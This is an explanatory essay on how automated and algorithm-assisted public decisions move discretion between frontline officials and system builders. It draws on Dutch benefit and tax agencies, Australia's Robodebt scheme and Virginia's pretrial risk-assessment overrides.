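# Where Discretion Resides When Algorithms Automate or Assist Human Decisions

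## Discretion and the two ways to use an algorithm in a decision

Discretion is the power to choose among outcomes that the rules permit. A tax inspector who may waive a penalty has it, and so does a judge who can release a defendant or set bail. Benefits agencies, tax authorities, courts and banks make many such choices, and many of them now use algorithms, which are procedures specified exactly enough for a computer to carry out. An organisation can let the algorithm's output take effect automatically or show it to an official who then decides. Either arrangement can change who holds discretion, and the holders may include programmers, analysts and managers who set targets, whom the public never meets.

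### Why officials have choices to make

The standard account of discretion in public services, Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), predates most of this software. It examines teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges, who deal with citizens directly and have wide latitude over what those citizens receive. Lipsky called them street-level bureaucrats, though "frontline staff" is plainer. The book's central claim is that their decisions, routines and shortcuts add up to the policy the public gets, whatever the legislature wrote.

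Lipsky argued that a thick rulebook can give such people more discretion. The regulations in most American welfare departments were so long and changed so often that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic conditions of eligibility. Staff also have to choose between rules that contradict one another. Scarce resources have a similar effect. Police officers cannot arrest everyone they see committing an offence, and federal civil-rights officers had too many duties for their resources, so they set their own priorities. Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), in *Automated Discretion*, name the same two conditions, scarce resources and rules that leave room for choice.

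*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how wide officials' discretion could be when the Dutch awarded student grants without computers. Officials had to estimate the incomes of shopkeepers who kept no proper accounts, and they might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw an applicant arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could pay for an education. The car was private information, meaning a fact about the case that a person can observe but that is missing from the file an algorithm works from. The episode supports both sides of the argument about discretion, because the official noticed something relevant, but another student whose car was parked out of sight would have got the money.

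Lipsky doubted that anyone could remove much of this latitude. Some situations are too complicated to reduce to instructions. Others call for a response to the particular person. For example, the public wants consistent sentencing but also wants judges to notice unusual circumstances. Discretion also supports the self-respect of staff and encourages clients to believe that the worker can help them. Lipsky wrote that these services need human judgment "for which machines cannot substitute", but this claim was about jobs that involve a good deal of judgment. Lipsky called discretion relative and allowed that an officer handling gun permit applications may exercise very little.

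Using discretion means choosing within the rules, not breaking them. An officer uses discretion by letting a minor offence pass where the law cannot sensibly require an arrest every time. Lipsky also describes police in Washington, D.C., who reported that most burglaries involved goods worth less than fifty dollars, the threshold for a serious offence, and so recorded a large fall in serious crime. If they deliberately understated the values, they broke the rules. Software can affect the two kinds of conduct separately. A form that rejects impossible entries may prevent some falsification without limiting discretion, but a program that always produces one outcome where the law allows three removes a lawful choice from the official.

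Scholars draw this line differently. Hupe (2013), in *Dimensions of Discretion*, separates the freedom a rule maker grants from the way an official uses it. Hupe also reports a related contrast between *de jure* discretion, a recognised right to decide, and *de facto* discretion, which an official may have simply because nobody exercises effective control. Davis's much-quoted 1969 definition refers to the "effective limits" on an officer's power, so it covers both. Under the narrower definition, an unsupervised official who ignores the rules has power but is not exercising discretion.

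### One claim, two designs

Suppose somebody has just applied for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age, and needs money before the first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) can pay an advance of up to the estimated first payment, but some requests are fraudulent. Imagine that a model estimates how likely this request is to be fraudulent and gives it a score of 0.7, and that the department has set the cut-off, the score at which the treatment of a case changes, at 0.6.

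In an automated design, the software declines the request and sends a letter. This decision is automated because it takes effect without a person judging the individual case. In an assisted design, an official sees the score on a screen, perhaps with a recommendation, which is an action the system proposes, such as "decline". The official telephones the claimant, learns that the odd-looking bank account belongs to a sister who is helping out, and approves the advance. This is an override, a choice to depart from the recommendation. If the official had agreed with the recommendation, the decision would still have been assisted, because a person made it after seeing the algorithm's output. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, illustrates the same difference with a spam filter, which removes messages by itself, and a bank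 employee who consults a computer's credit assessment before deciding on a loan.

A decision can be automated without prediction. Kela, Finland's benefits agency, automates only cases it considers indisputable, where the law and known facts settle the answer. It does not decide these cases with rules derived from machine learning or statistical modelling. When Kela awards child benefit this way, it uses no fraud score, and officials have nothing to weigh.

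Many agencies use selective automation, in which a computer decides some cases and people decide the rest. In the Netherlands, Zouridis and colleagues report, a computer decided 77% of child benefit applications in 2014, while civil servants handled those with a fraud flag or with foreign elements and missing data. Finnish law bars the full automation of discretionary benefits such as social assistance, according to Andrew's Selkouutiset Archive's *Clear News* (2026), a translated news digest, but the benefits agency Kela automatically refuses a social assistance claim if the customer has not sent bank statements and nothing else prevents automated processing. Kela had automated about 20% of its decisions by February 2026 and planned to reach about 80%. It also uses software to assist its staff by sorting customers' attachments and drafting translations that a person checks.

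The real British system is harder to classify than the imaginary one. DWP once required every new claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from December 2025, explains that a model now assesses requests in real time and refers the high-risk ones to an employee, who reviews the available information and approves or declines them. DWP doesn't show the employee a score or disclose that the model referred the case. It also mixes in a control group of other requests so that the employee can infer less from a referral alone. By DWP's measure, the model is about three times as effective as random selection at finding fraud risk.

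The model influences whose request gets a second look, but the employee judges that request without seeing a score or recommendation, so this is not an assisted decision in the strict sense. DWP states that there is no automated decision making and that a human makes every payment decision. In the same record, however, it compares requests that staff approve after a high-risk referral with requests "approved automatically", which are paid a median of one day sooner. An approval that nobody reviewed is also an automated decision, even if the claimant has no reason to complain. Such approvals may matter more than the refusals for understanding who controls the money. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years, while DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25 alone.

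### Formal and real authority

Putting a person at the end of the process settles who has the right to decide, but not who controls the result. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. For example, shareholders have formal authority over the board, but the board may in practice follow the top executives, who in turn often approve whatever the divisions propose.

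They attribute this to a difference in information. A superior and a subordinate face several possible projects that look identical before investigation, and at least one would do real damage. The superior has probability *E* of learning what each project is worth, and the subordinate has probability *e*. Both can raise their chances by putting in more effort. An informed superior picks the project that is best for her. If she is uninformed, she does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, provided their interests overlap enough. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the superior could reverse any proposal. If *E* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.9, the subordinate in effect decides 72% of the time.

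The superior's expected gain depends on how closely her preferences match the subordinate's. If her best project is worth *B* to her, and the subordinate's favourite is worth on average a fraction α of that, she can expect *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*, minus the cost of her own investigation. When α is close to 1, she loses little by approving the subordinate's proposal. Overload and urgency both shift real authority to the subordinate, because they leave the superior less chance to become informed.

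An official with a long queue of files and a recommendation on each is in much the same position as the busy superior. If the official signs every recommendation without the time or the means to form a separate view, the official has formal authority without real authority. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes the same risk, that people "rubber stamp" what a computer has prepared, and adds that some may follow the advice to reduce their own responsibility. Officials in the older agencies had real authority without formal authority. Bovens and Zouridis point out that welfare workers and tax inspectors made the decisions in practice, although the agency formally issued them.

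A high rate of agreement with an algorithm does not prove that officials are rubber-stamping. An official who investigates a case and reaches the same answer as the algorithm has kept real authority, but the signature looks the same as one given without reading. The analogy with a subordinate is also limited, because Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has private interests, such as perks or a better career, and a scoring model has none. The nearest equivalent is the goal someone chose for the model, and that person may have left the agency years ago.

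### The stages of a decision

A decision that involves an algorithm passes through up to eight stages: goal, data, score, cut-off, recommendation, final choice, appeal and revision of the system. System builders, meaning the policy staff, programmers, analysts and vendors who specify, build and change a system, do much of the work in the early stages, so one has to look well before the final choice to find out who has real authority.

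The goal is what the system should find or achieve. An employer who wants software to pick out good applicants must first define a good employee, and Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that "rarely late" and "sells the most" would favour different people. Such choices predate machine learning. Lipsky recounts that during the Nixon administration the federal welfare department audited local offices for clients wrongly accepted but not for those wrongly turned away, which gave staff a reason to avoid only the mistakes that favoured clients. The data come next, and include both the past cases from which a model learns and the facts entered about the new one. DWP trained its model on the characteristics of claims and the outcomes of earlier advances.

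The model computes a score from the data, and the cut-off determines what follows from it. Lowering a cut-off for fraud sends more claimants to a check without changing anyone's estimated risk. Turning the score into a recommendation requires another rule, because the same score could lead to "decline", "ask for proof of identity" or "telephone the claimant". A person then makes the final choice, or the output takes effect automatically.

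The person affected may appeal. DWP applies its standard appeal process to advances, with no separate route for cases the model picked out. Claimants it turns down can also ask again. Last, the organisation may revise the system. DWP retrains its model after a significant fall in performance or when a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities, and someone has to judge whether a fall is significant.

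| Stage | Who could be choosing: automated decision | Who could be choosing: assisted decision |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Legislators, managers and policy staff | The same people, though an official may weigh other lawful aims in a particular case |
| Data | Analysts and vendors select past cases; the claimant or a clerk enters the new one | The same people, and the official may add facts from an interview |
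| Score | Analysts and vendors, who select the model and its inputs; nobody where fixed legal rules suffice | Analysts and vendors |
| Cut-off | Managers and analysts, whose choice can settle the outcome | Managers and analysts, whose choice settles what the official sees |
| Recommendation | Usually no separate stage | Policy staff and programmers, who attach a proposed action to the score |
| Final choice | Nobody considers the individual case | The official, who can accept or override |
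| Appeal | A reviewer or judge, perhaps the first person to consider the case | A reviewer or judge, who may also have the official's reasons |
| Revision | Managers and system builders | The same people, who may also use the record of overrides |

Governments sometimes act on the belief that they can remove discretion by design. *The Role of Discretion in the Age of Automation* (Petersen, Christensen and Hildebrandt, 2020) describes how the Danish government agreed in 2018 to write new laws with "objective" rather than "subjective" criteria wherever possible, so that software could process more cases. Bovens and Zouridis argue that the choices pass instead to the people who design the systems. The questions are whether automation removes discretion or moves it to another stage and another person, and whether an official who still signs the decision keeps discretion over it.

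## Automated decisions: how choice moves from caseworkers to system builders

The claim that automation shifts discretion to system designers rests on the history of two Dutch agencies, one for student grants and one for traffic fines. Bovens and Zouridis divide that history into three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, an official judges the whole case and a computer, at most, keeps the records. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials fill in fixed electronic forms, and software proposes the decision or makes it. In a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff build or manage the software or deal with the public's questions and objections.

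### From grants officers to designers

At the street-level stage, grants officers decided whether a student was gifted enough and poor enough, and how much to award. They sometimes rang students to ask how they were getting on, and a manager signed off the result. The department installed computers in the mid-1960s, initially to store records and print decisions, but automating each step created pressure to standardize the one before it. A standard letter needs a fixed list of outcomes, which requires a standard assessment, which determines the facts officers must collect. By the early 1980s the officers could do little except accept or reject what the computer proposed. They remained formally responsible, but Bovens and Zouridis write that in practice they merely pressed a button to accept.

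In 1986 a new Student Finance Act specified in great detail how to assess applications, and form processors replaced the grants officers. They typed in what students had written, and the computer made the decision. A person considered the application only if the student objected. By 2002 students were increasingly entering their own data, and the agency was linking its system to those of the tax authority and the municipalities, so its need for form processors was shrinking too.

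Speeding fines changed more abruptly. Before 1990 a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, a prosecutor could lower the fine or drop the case, and a judge could ask why the driver was in a hurry. The Netherlands then moved these offences from criminal to administrative law. Now a camera photographs the number plate, police staff enter the data, and a central collection agency's computer sends out a fixed fine. A driver who could prove that a road sign was missing used to have a chance of paying less, but the new law removed that chance. In both cases, the legislators' new rules and the software together took away the officials' choices.

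Someone still has to turn the law into software. Statutes contain vague terms and competing definitions, and designers must choose one meaning for each. The designers of the student grants system, for example, had to convert the rules on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their interpretation. Their misreading applied to everyone the rule covered, whereas a grants officer's would have affected only that officer's own students. Bovens and Zouridis therefore regard system designers, legal policy staff and IT experts as the successors of the street-level bureaucrats, although they choose between rules and may never see an individual case.

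The change has considerable advantages. Software doesn't judge applicants on informal observations, such as whether they came by car. Bovens and Zouridis also cite research by Groothuis and Svensson (2000), who found that the legal quality of decisions improved greatly when expert systems fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the support was incomplete and civil servants relied on it too much. On that evidence, partly automating an office may be worse than automating it fully or not at all.

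Bovens and Zouridis limited their thesis to large "decision-making factories" that process thousands of similar cases under a legal framework. Laws in the form "if these conditions hold, pay this amount" translate easily into code, but laws that list interests for an official to weigh do not. They left open whether teaching, nursing and policing would change in the same way.

### Benefits and taxes without a caseworker

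Van Eck studied two such factories in 2015 and 2016, and Zouridis and colleagues use them to update the argument. Dutch child benefit begins when a municipality registers a birth in the population database. The details pass automatically to the Social Insurance Bank, the agency that pays the benefit, and its software prepares an application for the parents to check. In a standard case, they don't have to do anything else. The computer decides most applications (77% in 2014). It also changes the amount when the child turns six or twelve, or when a sibling arrives, and parents receive the underlying decision only if they ask for it. The bank then notifies another agency, whose computers start preparing an application for a means-tested supplement.

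Employers' payroll software calculates and withholds income tax on wages. The figures go through a social security agency to the tax authority, which fills in the return for the taxpayer to check and sign digitally. The computer decides about 90% of the 11 million annual returns, leaving roughly 1.1 million for officials. Each decision also sets the person's official income, which other agencies look up when they run means-tested schemes. An estimated 3.5 million more people pay wage tax without having to file a return, and their figures go straight into the national database.

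Agencies mostly do not check the substance of the data they receive, so an error in an employer's payroll could reduce somebody's benefit at an agency that has never dealt with the employer. Agencies also sometimes reuse a figure that only approximates what they need. Deciding that one definition of income is close enough to another is a choice about who gets money. Zouridis and colleagues found that information managers decided which data to use, while the agencies expected citizens to report any mistakes.

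The two agencies also separate easy cases from hard ones differently. The tax authority uses fraud-risk rules to pick out returns that may be inaccurate. At the Social Insurance Bank, cases are hard mainly for practical reasons. When a child is born abroad, for example, the data may not exist in digital form, or the law may be too complicated or expensive to program. An easy case here is one the software can process, so a family with unusual circumstances that the form doesn't record would probably count as easy too.

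Automated systems can make mistakes hard to correct, even when the law allows a full correction. Dutch agencies can legally withdraw a decision retroactively, as if they had decided correctly in the first place. But the systems in these two cases may store a decision as a two-digit code that nobody can delete, so staff can only attach a note that the code is wrong. If the code has already gone to other agencies, the citizen may have to persuade each of them to read the note, even after the first agency accepts that the decision was wrong.

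Even the IT experts could not isolate the decision rules from the rest of the administrative process. The programs were old, staff had added to them for years, and some rules were inside the online forms. System builders may therefore be applying their predecessors' choices without being able to find them. Ministers and senior managers keep formal authority, since they must approve new applications and links between agencies. Zouridis and colleagues nevertheless see wide latitude among the people who propose the changes, including developers at the fines agency and data analysts at the tax authority.

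### Do officials really lose their discretion?

Jorna and Wagenaar (2007) studied two other Dutch cases and concluded that information technology had concealed discretion without shifting it. Zouridis and colleagues, who report the study, attribute this to a loss of personal contact. Managers, legal advisers and policymakers had once talked with operational staff, but work instructions, reports and management information systems replaced those conversations. Staff still interpreted cases, but Petersen and colleagues, who also summarize the study, write that the technology could not capture the informal side of their work.

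The objection is serious where an official still enters the facts. An official who has to record whether a claimant "lives alone" can settle the case through that one field, and a manager who reads the monthly figures will see only a completed form. Zouridis and colleagues accept that staff in complex areas of law can still control decisions through the inputs. The objection is much weaker for Dutch child benefit, where the data come from another agency's database and no official handles a standard claim. The two accounts are compatible because discretion can be hidden at one stage of a decision and moved at another.

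In *Automation and discretion*, de Boer and Raaphorst (2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and product safety authority. Of these, 82 used a new system called INSPECT, which generated a verdict from the observations they entered. The verdict could include a fine, and inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. The survey measured perceived discretion by asking whether working with the enforcement policy felt like a harness. It also measured three aspects of enforcement style: strictness about rules and sanctions, readiness to explain rules and weigh mitigating circumstances, and attention to the opinions of others, such as fellow inspectors.

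Inspectors who used INSPECT felt they had less discretion (a standardised coefficient of −0.086, where 0 means no relationship). They were also stricter (0.097) and paid more attention to others' opinions (0.109), while their readiness to explain and make allowances did not differ clearly. De Boer and Raaphorst had expected the loss of discretion to explain the change in style, but the indirect effect on strictness through discretion was close to zero (−0.001). They suggest that the software may steer inspectors directly by making them fit their observations into a rule-based structure.

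These associations are weak. Only the one for strictness is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the other two are significant only at 10%. A single survey also cannot rule out that the 82 users differed from their colleagues before they started using the system. The result still counts against the view that discretion is the main thing automation changes, because the inspectors' behaviour seems to have changed by some other route. The minister stopped INSPECT's development in April 2019 because of high costs and poor project management.

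Automation went further in Trelleborg, a Swedish town of about 45,000 people. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen (2022), in *Digital Discretion*, describe how the municipality built software to process social assistance, the benefit of last resort. One manager said the municipality filmed a caseworker at work and programmed the software from the film. The software logs in to the case system as a caseworker would, copies over the application, checks other benefits and produces a decision. According to municipal reports, it handles 85% of digital applications at least partly and 30% entirely.

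Caseworkers still influence many of these decisions earlier in the process. They meet the applicant, discuss how the person might find work and draw up a plan of activities. The software later checks that such a plan is in operation. Staff also deal with complicated refusals, because a refusal can have many grounds and the municipality must justify the one it gives. Managers now make other choices, including how far to trust an applicant, which a caseworker would once have decided. Trelleborg at first did not require applicants to prove their income or expenses and checked about one application in ten. In May 2019 it began to require some documents from new applicants.

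One caseworker in the study was glad to apply the law without facing applicants who might be angry or threatening, although some staff had earlier resisted the new division of work. *Digital discretion*, Busch and Henriksen's review of 44 articles, had suggested that such technology can strengthen ethical and democratic values but weaken professional and relational ones. Ranerup and Zinner Henriksen found support for professional values in Trelleborg too. But their local interviews were with two politicians, three managers and two caseworkers. They interviewed no applicants, so the study lacks applicants' views of their relationship with caseworkers.

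### Where the written rules run out

Danish child protection is much harder to turn into software. Petersen and colleagues did four weeks of fieldwork in one municipality, observing five social workers, attending ten meetings and conducting 21 interviews. Some of the rules would be easy to program, such as the four-month deadline for examining a child's situation. But under the same law, social workers must also consider "any other matters of relevance", which a programmer cannot list in advance, and make the examination no more comprehensive than its purpose requires.

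One social worker had to find a home for a 16-year-old girl who did not want to move to a new foster family. The law listed a room of one's own as a possible placement and, as far as the social worker knew, set no minimum age. She offered the girl a room with financial support, and the girl agreed. A rule that allowed this from age 16 would have produced the same decision for this girl, but also for the 16-year-olds who, according to the social worker, could not cope alone.

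Petersen and colleagues mainly dispute the belief, common in Danish debates about automation, that discretion means one person's whim. Social workers took doubtful cases to team meetings, partly so that a family's treatment would not depend on which caseworker it had, and they needed a manager's approval for financial help. When one social worker recommended taking three children into care against their parents' wishes, a municipal committee refused. A national appeals board then called for an investigation of the parents' abilities, and the committee approved the placement the second time. This is good evidence that several people check such a decision, but weaker evidence of consistency, since nobody tested whether another municipality would have treated the family the same way.

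Petersen and colleagues argue that discretion cannot be automated, because once automated it is by definition no longer discretion. This is partly a dispute about words. Like caseworkers, designers choose among readings that the law permits, but they have to choose before an individual case arises.

*Street–Level Algorithms* (Alkhatib and Bernstein, 2019) centres on the same problem of timing. In its main example, mothers protested in 2008 against Facebook's action over photographs of breastfeeding. Facebook relaxed its ban on nudity, and its moderation team then had to decide whether a photograph counted as breastfeeding if the baby wasn't eating, or if an older child, an adult or an animal was at the breast. The team could discuss the purpose of the exception and refine it before deciding. A trained classifier sorts the same photograph by the boundary it learned from past examples, sometimes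 with high confidence. People can retrain it only after the decision, and they may not know they need to until somebody complains.

Alkhatib and Bernstein describe what officials are able to do, but many officials do less when they are busy. They also acknowledge that people can use discretion in a prejudiced way. Their argument fits a fixed classifier better than a current language model, which can reason about the purpose of a written policy before it answers. An agency that used such a model would still need someone to decide whether the model's interpretation of a new case should apply to later ones.

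### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated the recovery of supposedly overpaid benefits using a rule that was wrong from the beginning. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 in four successive programmes, according to *Part A*, an account by the Australian Public Service Commission. People on benefits had to report their income every fortnight. The Department of Human Services compared those reports with annual income data from the tax office. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains that the department divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in each fortnight. If that figure did not match what the person had reported, the system raised a debt.

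Suppose a student receives a benefit from July to December and correctly reports no income. She then leaves the benefit and earns A$26,000 from January to June. Averaging this correct annual total over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 per fortnight, so she seems to have concealed A$13,000 during the 13 fortnights when she had no income. Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the official inquiry, points out in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that the method assumes stable earnings throughout the year. This assumption is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year.

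People chose this method. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, traced the scheme to staff of the Department of Human Services, who proposed it to ministers in a February 2015 minute, according to extracts in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). A separate department, Social Services, had obtained legal advice in 2014 and raised concerns about averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concluded that an official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or attempted to, by leaving that advice out of a response. The official also told the Ombudsman, knowing it was misleading, that Human Services had revised its plans for averaging to meet those concerns.

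According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024), an overview by the financial regulator, the Royal Commission found that the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. The choice to average income was therefore a breach of the rules, not an exercise of discretion. Bovens and Zouridis worried about designers choosing among lawful readings of a statute with little supervision, but people in that position can also apply an unlawful reading to everyone at once. About 526,000 people received debt notices under Robodebt, according to Information Age.

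Robodebt's use of averaging predated its software. BTW Media, a trade site, notes that earlier compliance work had also used tax data to find mismatches, and that the scheme began with a manual programme in 2015. The 2016 online version removed most of the work of compliance officers, who had investigated cases, checked discrepancies and contacted the people concerned. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* reports that the government was sending out more than 20,000 notices a week before Christmas 2016.

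Recipients now had to establish what they had earned. The department expected them to enter old pay details online or get records from former employers, and if they did not, the system could use the average instead. The letters did not explain the basis of the debt, as UTS (2023) points out, so recipients could not tell whether it was wrong or unlawful. Our imaginary student would have had to work out for herself that somebody had spread her wages over months when she had no job.

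Some people challenged their debts and won. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous first-tier decisions, but the scheme continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the rule kept producing others. Alkhatib and Bernstein's point that people can correct an algorithm only afterwards may be too hopeful here, because correction also depends on someone with authority over the system wanting to make it. The government stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action, reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging, and apologised.

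IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Commission called the removal of people a key factor in the harm. An officer who telephoned the student would probably have learned about her job and asked for payslips. But an officer under orders to accept the average would have raised the same unlawful debt more slowly. A human check would have helped if the officer had the time to collect actual pay records and the power to reject the average.

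### What Australia changed

The Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear route to review, and make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. Bovens and Zouridis had proposed similar measures in 2002, calling for public access to the decision trees, supervision of government IT, and hardship clauses for circumstances the program did not cover. To narrow the gap between system builders and frontline staff, the Commission recommended genuine consultation with those staff during design and better ways for them to report problems afterwards. It also wanted a system for alerting senior officials to tribunal decisions with wider legal significance.

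In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 recommendations, fully or in principle, by Services Australia's count. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the legal scholar Carney examines the reforms that followed and concludes that individuals are better protected against violations of their rights, and that the new mechanisms have some untested potential to address wider harms. Carney argues that the reforms do little about the structural reasons why governments build such systems.

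An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) reports that a program now calculates Australians' aged care support packages from data that a human assessor enters, and that the assessor cannot override the result. In Bovens and Zouridis's terms, this is a screen-level bureaucracy. An assessor who thinks a package is too small can do nothing about it, except perhaps enter different data.

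## Assisted decisions: what staff choose before and after the score appears

Pretrial officers in Virginia can openly depart from a computer's recommendation, and some also adjust the data behind it. Between a person's arrest and trial, these officers interview the defendant in jail, calculate a score for the risk that the defendant will miss court or face a new arrest, and report to the judge who decides on release. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in this kind of work and visited eight jurisdictions. The first 26 interviews covered 11 states. The other 48 were in Virginia, where all 35 pretrial agencies use the same instrument and database under one state department, so different rules alone don't explain uneven practice there.

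### The interview in jail

Pretrial officers need jail staff to bring defendants to a secure room for interviews, so jail staff can affect whether an interview happens, though no rule gives them that choice. Some ask only whether the defendant wants to talk to the pretrial agency, without explaining what the interview is for. Pretrial officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff invented refusals to save themselves work. A manager who took the problem to the sheriff concluded that little would change. Pretrial officers also decide whether a defendant is too hostile or intoxicated to interview.

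A defendant who is not interviewed gets no score. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' instruction manual, *Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument* (2021), requires the officer to record why there was no interview. The permitted reasons include bad behaviour, intoxication and refusal. But the entry for a real refusal looks the same as the entry for someone nobody asked. A public defender told Riley that courts hold a note of non-cooperation against the client, although not wanting to talk to a pretrial officer has nothing to do with turning up for trial.

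### Eight answers and a matrix

After the interview, the officer answers eight questions, and the software adds up the points. A felony charge for drugs, theft or fraud adds three points. Current criminal justice supervision, another pending charge, a past conviction and a history of drug abuse add two each. Two or more missed court dates, two or more violent convictions and unemployment add one each, so the maximum is 14.

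Most of these answers come from official records, but those on employment and drug abuse depend heavily on the officer. Under the manual, a job counts if the defendant works regularly for at least 20 hours a week. One officer told Riley that he applied this threshold whether or not the person paid tax on the wages, because he thought the question was about structured use of time. He was using discretion, since the manual does not cover undeclared work. Another officer in the same agency applied the wrong rule, requiring 30 hours and excluding odd jobs.

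The manual gives officers more discretion in assessing drug abuse. It lists several signs of chronic abuse, including past treatment, however long ago, and any one of them may be enough. One officer looked for counselling, convictions or positive tests. An officer elsewhere relied entirely on conversation, and asked follow-up questions because "a while" might mean two or three years to her and three days to an addict. The form records each officer's answer but not the definition the officer used.

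The software then converts the points into one of six risk levels, and staff have no choice in this calculation. Next, the officer selects the category of the most serious current charge, and a matrix called the Praxis combines it with the risk level to produce a recommendation.

| Risk level (points) | Non-violent offence or driving under the influence | Violent misdemeanour | Violent felony or firearm offence |
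|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (0–2) | Release | Release | Release |
| 2 (3–4) | Release | Release | Release |
| 3 (5–6) | Release | Release | Detain |
| 4 (7–8) | Release | Release | Detain |
| 5 (9–10) | Release | Detain | Detain |
| 6 (11–14) | Detain | Detain | Detain |

The full matrix also sets the level of supervision after release, up to weekly meetings. It does not apply to homicide and a few other charges.

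A hypothetical defendant is charged with a violent misdemeanour. He is on supervised probation and has a pending charge, a past conviction and a history of drug abuse, which gives him eight points. He works 25 hours a week. An officer who uses a 20-hour threshold records him as employed, and the matrix recommends release. An officer who requires 30 hours records him as unemployed, which adds a ninth point and changes the recommendation to detention. In the second case, the database shows that the man was unemployed and that the officer agreed with the matrix.

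Some officers do this on purpose. One told Riley that when a defendant was close to getting a different recommendation, the officer would change the answers on employment or drug history to see whether the result changed. It usually didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the benefit and sometimes did not.

Dropping the interview would remove some of these choices, but criminal records also need interpretation. The Public Safety Assessment, a rival instrument that needs no interview, uses prior violent convictions, so somebody has to decide which local offences are violent. The pretrial manager of a rural county in another state told Riley that counties there did this differently. Some received finished scores from the state, others received the values of the risk factors, and others worked from raw data with little guidance. The state agency had told them to use the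 software's fields however made most sense to them. Whoever labels an offence as violent affects every later defendant with that conviction, and so resembles the designers of the Dutch grants system more than an officer handling a single case.

### The recommendation and the court

The officer now enters a staff recommendation of release or detention, or declines to make one. If the recommendation differs from the matrix, the officer must give a reason. Each agency has to agree with the matrix in at least 85% of cases.

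Officers gave Riley very different reasons for overriding. One recommended detention for homeless daily heroin users because she expected them to relapse and perhaps die. The instrument predicts only missed hearings and new arrests, so she was adding a goal that its designers had left out. Another officer distrusted a favourable score for a first-time defendant charged with arson because the agency knew almost nothing about the person. That officer recommended release with a community plan.

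Both officers were responding to something about the defendant, but others were thinking about blame. One did not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offences, just because of the "optics" of the charge. Another recommended against bond in rape cases so that a later crime could not "come back on" the agency, and preferred to leave the overriding to the judge. These overrides use no private information, because the matrix already includes the type of charge. One agency guarded against blame differently, by printing a disclaimer on its reports that the computer's recommendation was not the staff's opinion.

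An officer can also leave the recommendation unchanged and argue against it in the form's box for mitigating and aggravating considerations. The manual's examples are a 20-year-old conviction and a long history of alcohol abuse. Riley identifies such written explanations as a way around the limit on overrides. They leave a record, but the software does not count them.

The report then goes to court, where the judge has formal authority over release. These hearings last two to five minutes (Esthappan 2025, *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*), so the judge has little time to investigate what the officer wrote.

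Pretrial staff also enter the judge's decision, and the software records whether it agrees with the staff recommendation, but not whether it agrees with the matrix. Suppose the matrix recommended release, the officer changed this to "detain" and the judge denied bail. The software would record agreement. If the judge had released the defendant, as the matrix recommended, it would record disagreement and staff would have to explain it. The software counts a secured bond as release, even though a defendant who cannot raise the money stays in jail. An analyst could recover the matrix's recommendation from another field, but the agreement field alone would be misleading about who followed the algorithm.

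### What an override rate leaves out

Riley uses "override" for all these ways of influencing the result, including changes to the inputs, and describes them along four dimensions. Formality is the extent to which rules, policies or conventions govern the behaviour. Traceability is whether it leaves a record, and whether that record identifies the officer. Observability concerns who can see it, and enforceability whether it violates an explicit rule. Applied to Virginia, the dimensions separate the officers' practices roughly like this:

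| Practice | Formality | Traceability | Observability | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering a different recommendation | State rules provide for it | The officer's name and a written reason | The court and the state | Allowed, within the agency's 15% |
| Writing a paragraph for or against release | State rules provide for it | Text in the report | The court | Allowed, with no limit on how often |
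| Changing a doubtful answer to move the score | Informal | The final answer, without the motive | Probably nobody else | A breach only if the answer contradicts the manual |
| Treating a defendant as unfit for interview | State rules provide for it | A reason from a list | People in the jail; the court may see a note | A breach only if the reason is false |

The override rate captures an officer's discretion only when the officer rejects the software's recommendation. If the officer instead changes an answer to get the recommendation they want, the case counts as agreement. The calculation omits defendants without a score.

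In a hypothetical example, an officer has 100 eligible defendants and considers ten of them unfit for interview. Of the other 90, the officer formally overrides the recommendation in nine cases, changes it in five by deciding how to record a doubtful answer, and writes a paragraph against it in twelve more. The recorded override rate is 10% (nine of 90), but the officer's judgment influenced 36 of the 100 cases. A stricter limit on overrides could lower the rate while pushing officers towards the other three methods.

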